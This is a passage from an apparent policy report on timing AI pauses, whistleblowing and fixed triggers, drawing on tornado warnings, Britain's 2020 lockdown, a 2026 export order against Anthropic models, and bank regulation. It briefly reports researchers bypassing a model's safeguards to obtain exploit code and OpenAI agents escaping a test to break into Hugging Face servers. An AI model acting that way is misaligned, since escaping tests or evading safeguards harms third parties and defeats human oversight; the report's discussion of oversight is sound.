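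Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries but did not observe how people responded to warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways their model missed. The surveys asked people what they did or would do, and people often describe their own behavior too favorably. Lim and colleagues may have found a positive link only because people who follow the weather closely both notice false alarms and take shelter. Simmons and Sutter's result deserves somewhat more weight because they measured the harm that warnings are meant to prevent.

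An experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015 avoids some of these problems. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. Different groups received different rates of false alarms. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, while slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Telling participants the probability of frost improved both their compliance and decisions.

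That last result suggests an easy way to protect a power. The overseer can give the chance of disaster as, say, 20 percent and explain why that is enough to justify acting. An uneventful month would not contradict that announcement, but it would make an overseer who had called disaster certain look foolish. However, participants were judging a game about road salt, and voters or investors might not judge a costly intervention as calmly.

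Hurricane evacuations are closer to the expensive powers in this report, because they take days and cost families money. In 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the Carolina coast within two months of each other. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents how they had decided whether to leave, and reported in 1998 that a needless evacuation for Bertha had little influence on decisions about Fran. The study covers only one earlier false alarm, and people on that coast already knew that hurricanes were real and hard to predict.

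American forecasters have tried to protect the credibility of tornado warnings by issuing fewer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised the threshold for a warning without getting better at forecasting, so they missed more tornadoes and average notice fell from about 15 minutes to 8. A study by Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the weather service could not save lives by trading one for the other, though Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. An overseer that holds back to protect its credibility faces the same tradeoff, and may lose as much by acting late as it gains in trust.

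### Britain waits, March 2020

In March 2020, some of the British government's advisers argued that the public would tire of restrictions, so a lockdown started too soon would fail when infections were highest. They called this "behavioural fatigue". Their concern was whether people would keep obeying a single long measure, which is a different question from whether people will accept a second one.

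Boris Johnson testified that when he was prime minister, his chief scientific adviser and chief medical officer repeatedly warned him about it, according to David Halpern of the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a British government unit. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) also attributed the government's initial delay to this fear.

The evidence at the time suggested that people would keep complying. Halpern, who attended meetings of the government's scientific advisers, recalls that a review of earlier quarantines had found high compliance, and that records from American cities during the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 had shown the same. People also tend to follow a rule when they see their neighbours following it. He adds that people can tire of something and still keep doing it, as those who run for exercise do.

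The UK government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. Nation.Cymru's *Government 'chaos' and failure to tackle Covid cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (2025) reports modelling that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in England up to July by 48 percent, or about 23,000. It also reports that the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, found that the theory of behavioural fatigue had "no grounding in behavioural science".

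The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, adds that several government teams gave advice about behaviour, and that it was sometimes unclear who was accountable for that advice, including the advice on fatigue. The government made too little use of the group of independent behavioural scientists it could consult.

About 48,000 people died in England's first wave, and locking down a week earlier would have reduced this to about 25,000. On these figures, waiting was right only if the extra fatigue from an earlier start would have caused another 23,000 deaths, nearly doubling the smaller toll. But the public would have been only one week more tired of lockdown on any given date, and with fewer infections the government might have been able to end it sooner.

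The estimate of 23,000 is disputable. The Spectator Australia's *Covid report* (2025) notes that critics immediately objected that modelling does not establish anything. No one can observe what would have happened, so any figure must come from a model, and the exact number deserves little confidence. The count also stops in July. As the models of a single lockdown show, stopping an epidemic early leaves more people susceptible, so some of the avoided deaths might have happened in later waves. But Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, and people who avoided infection until then had a much better chance of surviving.

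Fear of fatigue does not explain the whole delay. The Inquiry also blamed misleading assurances from the health department, Johnson's optimism, and a shortage of tests that hid the spread of the virus. The belief about fatigue made waiting look prudent, but ministers might have waited a few days even without it.

Britain's later experience is better evidence about repeated use. The government imposed a second national lockdown in England on 5 November 2020, and there were further lockdowns in 2021, so the first had not used up the power. The Inquiry found that ministers again acted too late that autumn and that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November one shorter or unnecessary, but it did not find that the public had become ungovernable.

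Trust suffered, partly because of how officials behaved. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers undermined public confidence, and that confusion between advice and law weakened compliance. According to Nation.Cymru, the inquiry also found that parties in Downing Street significantly increased the risk that people would abandon the rules. The government could have imposed the same lockdowns without the parties, so using the power did not cause all of the loss of support.

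Repeated use probably did reduce compliance somewhat. Halpern says that compliance in American cities in 1918–19 began to weaken in later lockdowns, and that Covid-19 followed the same pattern. His evidence therefore counts against waiting in March 2020, but it supports a weaker form of the idea of pausing credit, in which people accept a burdensome measure readily the first time and less readily after that.

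Governments also learned from repetition. When the Delta variant arrived in 2021, all four British governments delayed lifting restrictions until more people were vaccinated. The Inquiry attributes this to their experience of earlier lockdowns. Written plans had helped them much less, because officials had widely believed before the pandemic that Britain was ready for one.

In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett says that governments should avoid lockdowns if at all possible, and that they must act promptly to do so. If the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary. The government held back its weaker powers to preserve public patience, and then needed its strongest one.

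### Washington switches off a model

The export-control order of June 2026 is the closest thing to a test of these ideas on an AI company. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners working on computer security. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and required Anthropic to block access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

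The government's reason was national security. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find weaknesses in software, and once it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The order gave no details of the concern.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed only what other models could already do. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It warned that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts.

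Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who could not tell whether the order was meant to punish Anthropic or protect national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. The question of punishment arose because in February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would drive Chinese-born researchers out of American labs. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic was solely to blame because it had advertised its models as dangerous.

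The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms set out in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

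Anthropic also trained a new filter. It says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but stops more harmless requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order was a false alarm, since anyone who wanted to exploit those weaknesses could have used another model. The company benefits from this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison. It also reports that the government's testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards to be extremely strong.

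The apparent false alarm did not stop the government from intervening again. While the controls were still in force, it asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The first intervention had needed a legal order, but OpenAI complied with this request, although Sam Altman said publicly that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI released the models more widely in July, after the government had previewed them.

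It is unclear whether the Fable 5 order made the later request effective. Companies had just seen the government shut down a product in a few hours, and Fortune (2026) notes that the risk of another shutdown could threaten Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI might have agreed to limit GPT-5.6 without the Fable 5 order, because the president had already signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most advanced models.

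The order may also have weakened the power in ways that take longer to appear. Some European legislators described the order as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to develop its own AI, according to Sobhan. The next American order won't reach countries and companies that have moved to models from elsewhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and advises businesses to work out which of their tools depend on such models in case it happens again. A future order would do less harm to businesses that follow this advice, and they would have less reason to oppose it.

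The order showed that a government can stop the release of a model within a day, and some supporters of an early pause accept that they had underestimated this. But Anthropic could keep developing new models while the order was in force. Some people who want development to stop think halting only releases does more harm than good, because it keeps outside researchers from examining models that companies continue to improve. The order also didn't require an agreement with another country, and reaching one is likely to be the slowest part of arranging a real pause.

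### First uses and later ones

Both sides can be right about different uses of the same power. Suppose a pause works only if its machinery works and the public supports it, and that these two conditions are independent. Building and testing the machinery during a first pause raises its chance of working from 50 to 90 percent. Public support starts at 90 percent and falls by a third after every false alarm. The table also shows a power whose machinery was reliable from the start.

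| False alarms so far | Chance that an untested power works next time | Chance that a well-tested power works next time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 81% |
| One | 54% | 54% |
| Two | 36% | 36% |
| Three | 24% | 24% |

The first false alarm strengthens the untested power because the gain in machinery outweighs the loss of support. It weakens the well-tested power, which has nothing to gain from practice. Each later false alarm weakens both. The argument for practice is therefore strongest for a power nobody has tried, such as an international pause, and weakest for one officials already know how to use, such as ordering one company to withdraw a model.

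Depletion alone may still not justify waiting. In the running example, the overseer loses 0.27 × 29, or about 8, because of the fall from 81 to 54 percent, but it gains 10 by acting on the first danger. If the gain were only 5, it should save the power.

The loss of a third after each false alarm is an invented figure, and the evidence suggests that the real loss varies a great deal. Tornado warnings lose much less, but sheltering for half an hour takes little effort, and people who live with tornadoes don't doubt that they exist. The tornado studies are less informative about rarer and more disruptive measures. Lockdowns are a better comparison for those, and Britain's experience suggests that a government can repeat even a very disruptive measure within months if the danger is plain to everyone. But an AI pause that prevented a disaster would leave no visible evidence of the danger, such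 as full hospitals, to justify it.

It is even harder to estimate how much the machinery for using a power improves with use. The British governments handled the Delta wave better than the first wave, but by then they also had a vaccine. The American government needed less force with OpenAI than with Anthropic, but it had the executive order of 2 June to build on. In both cases, we can't tell how much of the difference came from officials' experience of using the power and how much came from changes in their circumstances.

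An overseer can also get much of the benefit of practice without a false alarm. In the table's terms, a drill that raised the machinery's chance of working to 90 percent without reducing support would leave the power 81 percent likely to work, compared with 54 percent after a needless pause. While development continued, governments could practise tracking chips and inspecting data centres, and companies could practise shutting down a training run. Supporters of an early pause also want to show the public that a government is willing to stop AI companies, and a drill can't do that. But if their main worry is that nobody knows how to pause, they have a stronger case for building the machinery now than for pausing now.

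## Disclosure by insiders, and powers that many people hold

A pause requires a government and a dismissal requires a board, but any employee who knows a secret can disclose it. Nobody can take back a disclosure, and each insider can normally make only one, but several insiders can each make their own. If one of 20 people who know a company's secrets discloses something and loses access, the other 19 can still report a later danger. In the running example, an insider who expects no more evidence about the present danger should therefore disclose it if the chance that some colleague could report a later one is above about 66 percent. A company lowers that chance if it responds to a leak by restricting what all its staff can see.

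When many people share a power, they can make two opposite errors. The most alarmed person may act when the others are right to hold back, or each person may wait for somebody else to act.

### The most alarmed person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any member can act alone, whatever the others think. Suppose that 20 people could each publish a secret that is better kept, and that each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

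1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when nobody in the group is selfish or careless, because the person who most overestimates the benefit of publishing decides for everyone. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value at an auction tends to win it and pay too much.

The curse also affects timing. If the 20 people's preferred publication months are centred on month 12, with a standard deviation of three months, the earliest will on average fall between months 6 and 7.

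In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether the magazine was wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to import a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting in 1859. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not, and Austin's went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

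Their remedy is the principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act, to the point where the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The obvious way to do this is to pool evidence and discuss it, but insiders may not know who else has the secret, and talking about it may reveal it to more people.

Someone who can't consult the others can still take their decisions into account. Her decision makes a difference only if everyone else has decided not to disclose, so she should judge the disclosure as if she knew that they had all decided against it. In the model, each person's estimate of a disclosure's value is the true value plus a random error. Values are measured in standard deviations of that error, and true values are centred on zero. If only one person can disclose, she should do so if her estimate is above 0. If two people can, each should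 disclose only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. The table shows the effects of different thresholds in a group of four.

| Each person acts if her estimate is above | Chance that someone makes a harmful disclosure (true value −1) | Chance that someone makes a useful one (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 9% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 50% |

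People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might follow existing laws and institutions, hold a vote among everyone able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go. In a group of five, a majority vote cuts the chance of the harmful disclosure from 58 to 3 percent. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias, though Bostrom and colleagues doubt that anyone would accept it.

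The main objection is that people who defied their peers have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the curse is real even if other pressures, such as deference to authority, have usually outweighed it. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as they should, in which case a deliberate rule would make them too timid.

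For whistleblowers, fear of the personal consequences has a similar effect to the remedy. An employee who expects to lose her job will not make a disclosure that seems only slightly worthwhile. If that fear raises each of four people's thresholds from 0 to 1, it corrects the curse, but if it raises them to 2, it prevents half of the useful disclosures.

### Everyone waits for somebody else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the opposite error, in which nobody acts. In the game it analyses, everyone receives a gain, G, if at least one person volunteers, but each volunteer gives up an amount, C. Everyone would rather somebody else volunteered, and if nobody does, they all miss out on G.

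Suppose each of N people holds back with probability q. A person who acts gets G − C for certain. A person who holds back gets G unless all the others hold back too, which is worth G(1 − qᴺ⁻¹) on average. If one option were better, everyone would choose it, so the two must be equal. This gives

q = (C/G)^(1/(N − 1))

When the personal loss from acting (C) is a tenth of the benefit (G), each person has a 10 percent chance of holding back in a group of 2 and an 89 percent chance in a group of 20. Nobody benefits from the waiting, because each person ends up on average with G − C, the same as if she had acted herself.

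The chance that nobody acts is qᴺ. It grows with the size of the group but never exceeds C/G.

| Cost of acting, as a share of the gain | Nobody acts in a group of 2 | Nobody acts in a group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 48% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

So personal cost matters more than the number of people who could act. G is what the volunteer herself gains, including any satisfaction from protecting other people, and if her cost C is greater than G, nobody acts. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* points out that people volunteer more often when failure would do more damage, and suggests increasing the damage on purpose. Making disasters worse would be a terrible way to prevent them, but reducing C has the same effect on the formula.

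The prediction for large groups is also less certain than it looks. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes that people dislike not knowing the odds that somebody else will act. In its model, large groups contain some people who always volunteer, so the good is certain to be provided.

A larger group makes both errors more likely, so we can't tell from its size which one to expect. Reckless disclosure is more likely when speaking would do the discloser little harm and people judge the evidence separately, while silence is more likely when the harm would be serious and the discloser knows that colleagues have seen the same evidence. The same secret can move from the second situation to the first. An employee who considers leaking a document risks her career, but once several newspapers have it, any editor can publish at little personal risk and may fear that a rival will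 do so first.

### Ellsberg and Boisjoly

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, to the *New York Times* in 1971. He faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct. Many others had read secret papers about the war and kept quiet. Ellsberg later said he should have gone to Congress and the press in 1964 or 1965, when he had documents at the Pentagon showing that the government was misleading the public about its plans. Most of the roughly 58,000 American deaths in the war came between then and 1971.

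Bostrom and colleagues treat Ellsberg as the hardest case for their principle, because an imagined vote among people with his security clearance would probably have gone against him. They suggest that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the truth. Including outsiders saves the principle but makes it vague, since a leaker can usually imagine an electorate that agrees with him.

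The volunteer's dilemma explains only part of the delay. In 1964 Ellsberg was still working on the policy he later opposed, so he was not simply waiting for a colleague to speak. The history he leaked did not exist until 1969, and he tried to get senators to release it before he went to a newspaper. He also expressed his regret knowing how the war had gone. Still, his case shows the damage a delay can do when the harm is already happening and grows every month.

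Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned his managers in writing that the boosters' rubber seals could fail and kill a crew. On the evening of 27 January 1986, he and other engineers argued against launching Challenger the next morning, because cold would stiffen the seals. The company's managers supported them at first, but changed their minds after NASA officials objected. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

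The volunteer's dilemma doesn't fit Boisjoly's case, because his colleagues spoke up too. A short launch delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of a crew and a shuttle, so the probability of disaster was probably far above the level needed to justify one. But the engineers were speaking to people who could overrule them and had a customer to please. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman, by contrast, went to directors who had the votes to act on it.

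Boisjoly probably could not have stopped the launch by calling a reporter that night. The reporter would have had about twelve hours to check a technical claim that NASA denied. The time for an outside disclosure was the six months after his memo, when the evidence was weaker but somebody could still have investigated it. An insider who tries internal channels first therefore needs to know how long an outside disclosure would take to work, and to go public while at least that much time remains.

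### Insiders at AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help. The letter revealed no secrets, so the signatories who still had access could disclose something later. It also spread the personal risk among 13 people. Even so, all four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests that they considered the risk high.

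An insider who resigns also gives up access, but need not reveal anything confidential. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report by the news site Semafor that three senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely because of Coxon's resignation. That is a large effect for one employee, but the report rests on anonymous sources. The senators also had other reasons to act, since AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI by early December, none of them from those senators.

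A mistaken resignation does much less harm than a mistaken leak, so the unilateralist's curse is a weak reason against resigning. A better reason to stay is that the most worried employees tend to leave first. If they all go, the people who remain will be those least likely to notice a danger or report it.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the researchers had shared.

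Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's promise to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the letter, which was addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers also warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

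Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three researchers shared. If OpenAI's account is right, each researcher relied on their own judgement of what was safe to pass on, as people do in the unilateralist's curse. If the researchers' account is right, the company punished a limited kind of disclosure that makes public leaks less necessary. In either case, colleagues may become more cautious because they do not know what they are allowed to share. If 20 people who had thought the harm to them from speaking would be a tenth of the benefit now think it would be half, the chance that none of them speaks rises from 9 to 48 percent.

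### How the law changes the timing

Whistleblower laws lower the personal cost of a disclosure, but they also set conditions, and those conditions affect when an insider can safely speak.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to investigate. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for catastrophic as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who sees early signs of something smaller or less certain therefore has a reason to wait for stronger evidence.

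Employees can also report that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, and the law's deadlines can help them decide when to do so. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly. An employee who knows of an incident can wait to see whether the company reports it. If the deadline passes without a report, the employee can report a clear breach without having to argue about the size of the danger. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

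In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may be a breach. Employees can report to their employer or directly to the authorities. The directive normally protects people who go to the press only if the authorities have failed to act within three months, or six in complex cases. Waiting three months carries about a 6 percent chance that the disaster comes first if the hazard is 2 percent a month, and a 27 percent chance if it is 10 percent a month. The directive therefore lets people go public without waiting if the danger is imminent or obvious, or if the authorities are unlikely to deal with it.

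The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, even if no law has been broken. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. An employer who retaliated would owe double back pay. Employers also could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report.

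One phrase in the bill could delay reports. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employee may have to show both that the danger exists and that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. No other federal whistleblower law has this requirement, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. A cautious employee would raise the matter internally, wait for an answer, and then wait to see whether it was adequate. The company could cite almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove the phrase.

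They also want it to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent, and to cover outside testers, who may see a problem at a company that doesn't employ them. Another of their amendments would presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help when outsiders can't tell why someone was dismissed, but only if the report went to someone on the law's list.

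In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that senators were still fighting over other parts of the bill on 12 November, and the whistleblower protections had not become law. A rival House draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect only reports of violations of federal law or regulations, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026). An employee who reported a dangerous but lawful system would have no protection under that draft.

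Making disclosure easier makes silence less likely but the unilateralist's curse more likely. Laws that protect confidential reports to officials, but not leaks to newspapers, reduce this problem because an official can check a mistaken report before it does harm. These laws work only if the official can act on a correct report. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous AI, and this power would take effect almost as soon as the bill became law. The bill would also place government testers inside AI companies, so that less would depend on an employee's decision to speak, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

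### Acting only if enough others do

A conditional pledge commits people to act only once a set number of others have made the same promise. It reduces both errors, because a lone alarmist cannot trigger it and nobody has to bear the whole burden of acting.

Suppose each of 20 insiders has a 60 percent chance of recognising a real danger and a 5 percent chance of seeing danger when there is none, and that everyone who is alarmed signs.

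| Signatures needed | They act on a false danger | They act on a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 8% | Over 99% |
| 11 | Under 0.1% | 76% |
| 20 | Almost never | Almost never |

Requiring three signatures removes most false alarms and misses almost none of the real dangers, while requiring a majority misses a quarter of real dangers. Requiring everyone to sign gives each person a veto, so the least worried person decides for all. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the mirror image of the unilateralist's curse. The figures assume that the insiders judge independently. If they all rely on the same faulty test, three signatures are hardly better evidence than one.

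The more an employer frightens its staff, the fewer signatures a pledge should require. If three-quarters of the alarmed insiders are too frightened to sign, a pledge that requires three signatures catches a real danger only 60 percent of the time. A pledge that requires one still catches it 96 percent of the time, and its false alarm rate falls to 22 percent.

American microbiologists acted together in this way in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The microbiologists were pausing their own experiments, and few had an employer who stood to lose billions.

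Under one proposal, researchers at the leading AI companies would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months once enough of their peers had promised the same. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Signing would carry little risk while the names stayed secret, and a company would find it harder to replace several hundred researchers than one. OpenAI's staff used a similar threat successfully in 2023, but they had a job offer from Microsoft and were defending the value of their shares. Researchers who stopped work over safety would risk both their jobs and their shares.

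The organisers would have to check that signatories worked at these companies without creating a list that an employer could obtain. Researchers on American work visas who lost their jobs would have about 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal, but if they didn't join a walkout, their employers could take the lead. If the public count of signatories stayed low, people might conclude that few researchers were worried, when many were only afraid to sign.

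The pledge can also lose its force over time. A walkout slows AI development only while companies need the people who walk out, and AI systems are doing a growing share of the research. If organisers wait for stronger evidence or more signatures, the threat may no longer matter to the companies.

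## Triggers fixed in advance, and powers divided into steps

A pledge to stop work once enough colleagues have signed is a trigger. People know less when they write a trigger than they will when the time comes to act, so writing one makes sense only if they expect their judgment to be worse by then.

Overseers often have reason to fix triggers in advance. When the time comes to decide, investors, staff and customers who would lose from an intervention will press the overseer to wait, while the people it would protect may not know they are in danger. The overseer can always hope that next month's figures will be better, and an overseer who approved a project has to admit a mistake to stop it. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this last effect in 1976 by asking business students to divide a company's research money. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it more in the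 next round than students who believed someone else had picked it.

With a trigger in place, anyone who wants to wait has to argue for breaking a rule. This doesn't always help. The safety board of the heart-drug trial had just approved a stopping boundary, but it let the trial continue when the results crossed that boundary.

In the running example, waiting to learn whether the danger is real is worth 16.2 if a real danger has a 10 percent chance of striking first and the overseer is certain to act on what it learns. The table compares this with an overseer that fails to act half the time, and with two triggers that replace the overseer's decision. Both triggers also go off for 10 percent of imaginary dangers.

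| Who or what decides | Value |
|---|---|
| An overseer who always acts on a real danger | 16.2 |
| An overseer who loses its nerve half the time | 8.1 |
| A trigger that detects 90 percent of real dangers | 13.8 |
| A trigger that detects 50 percent of real dangers | 7.3 |
| The 50 percent trigger, with the nervous overseer free to act when it stays silent | 11.4 |

A poor trigger is worse than a nervous overseer, but using both works better than using either alone. The overseer should therefore have to intervene once the trigger is met, but be free to act sooner.

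### Rules against discretion

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a calm and well-informed government can do better by binding itself. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain can announce that it will never build dams to protect them. But once people have moved in, building the dams becomes the best choice. People foresee this, so they build houses and the government ends up paying for dams.

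A regulator of AI companies could face the same problem. Suppose that society would lose 40 if a popular model were halted, and 30 on average if it kept running with its faults. A regulator who can decide at the time will leave the model running, and a company that expects this has little reason to fix the faults. If the regulator had to halt every faulty model, the company would spend 5 on repairs, and society would lose 5 instead of 30. The rule would still be better if repairs sometimes failed and the regulator had to halt the model, as long as this happened less than 62.5 percent of the time.

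This argument matters for one-shot powers because a successful threat leaves the power unused, but a threat succeeds only if the company believes it. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect two years later, so that nobody could adjust them to suit the moment.

The usual objection to fixed triggers is that nobody can foresee every case. Whoever writes a rule has to choose something to measure, and the danger may not show up in that measurement. A rule may also require an action that everyone can see is wrong in the circumstances. An escape clause deals with the second problem, but an overseer under pressure will be tempted to use it too often. American bank supervisors have tried both discretion and rules, and their record shows how each can fail.

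### Closing failing banks

In the early 1980s, high interest rates made many American savings banks insolvent. Regulators could have closed them, but instead cut the capital requirement from 5 to 3 percent and accepted looser accounting. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. Many of the banks grew quickly and made risky loans.

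The owners of an insolvent bank have a reason to gamble. Suppose a bank owes 10 more than it owns and makes a bet with equal chances of gaining 30 or losing 40. The bet loses 5 on average, but the owners end up with 20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so they gain 10 on average. The deposit insurer's expected loss rises from 10 to 25.

The regulators also hoped for a recovery, and politicians pressed them to be patient. In 1987, five senators met officials examining Lincoln Savings, whose owner had raised money for the senators' campaigns. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers more than $2 billion. The insurer also lacked the money to pay depositors if many banks closed at once, and no trigger could have solved that problem. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), later estimated that the whole crisis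 cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls. The table gives the levels for the simplest measure, capital as a share of total assets. Other ratios adjust for how risky the assets are.

| Level | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No restrictions |
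| Adequately capitalised | 4 to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a recovery plan, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by ordering a sale of shares or a change of managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The regulator must place the bank in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

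At the last deadline, the regulator may do something else if the FDIC agrees and they document why it would better protect the insurance fund, but they have to renew that decision every 90 days. If the bank's capital is still at the lowest level about a year later, the regulator must close the bank unless they certify that it is viable and improving.

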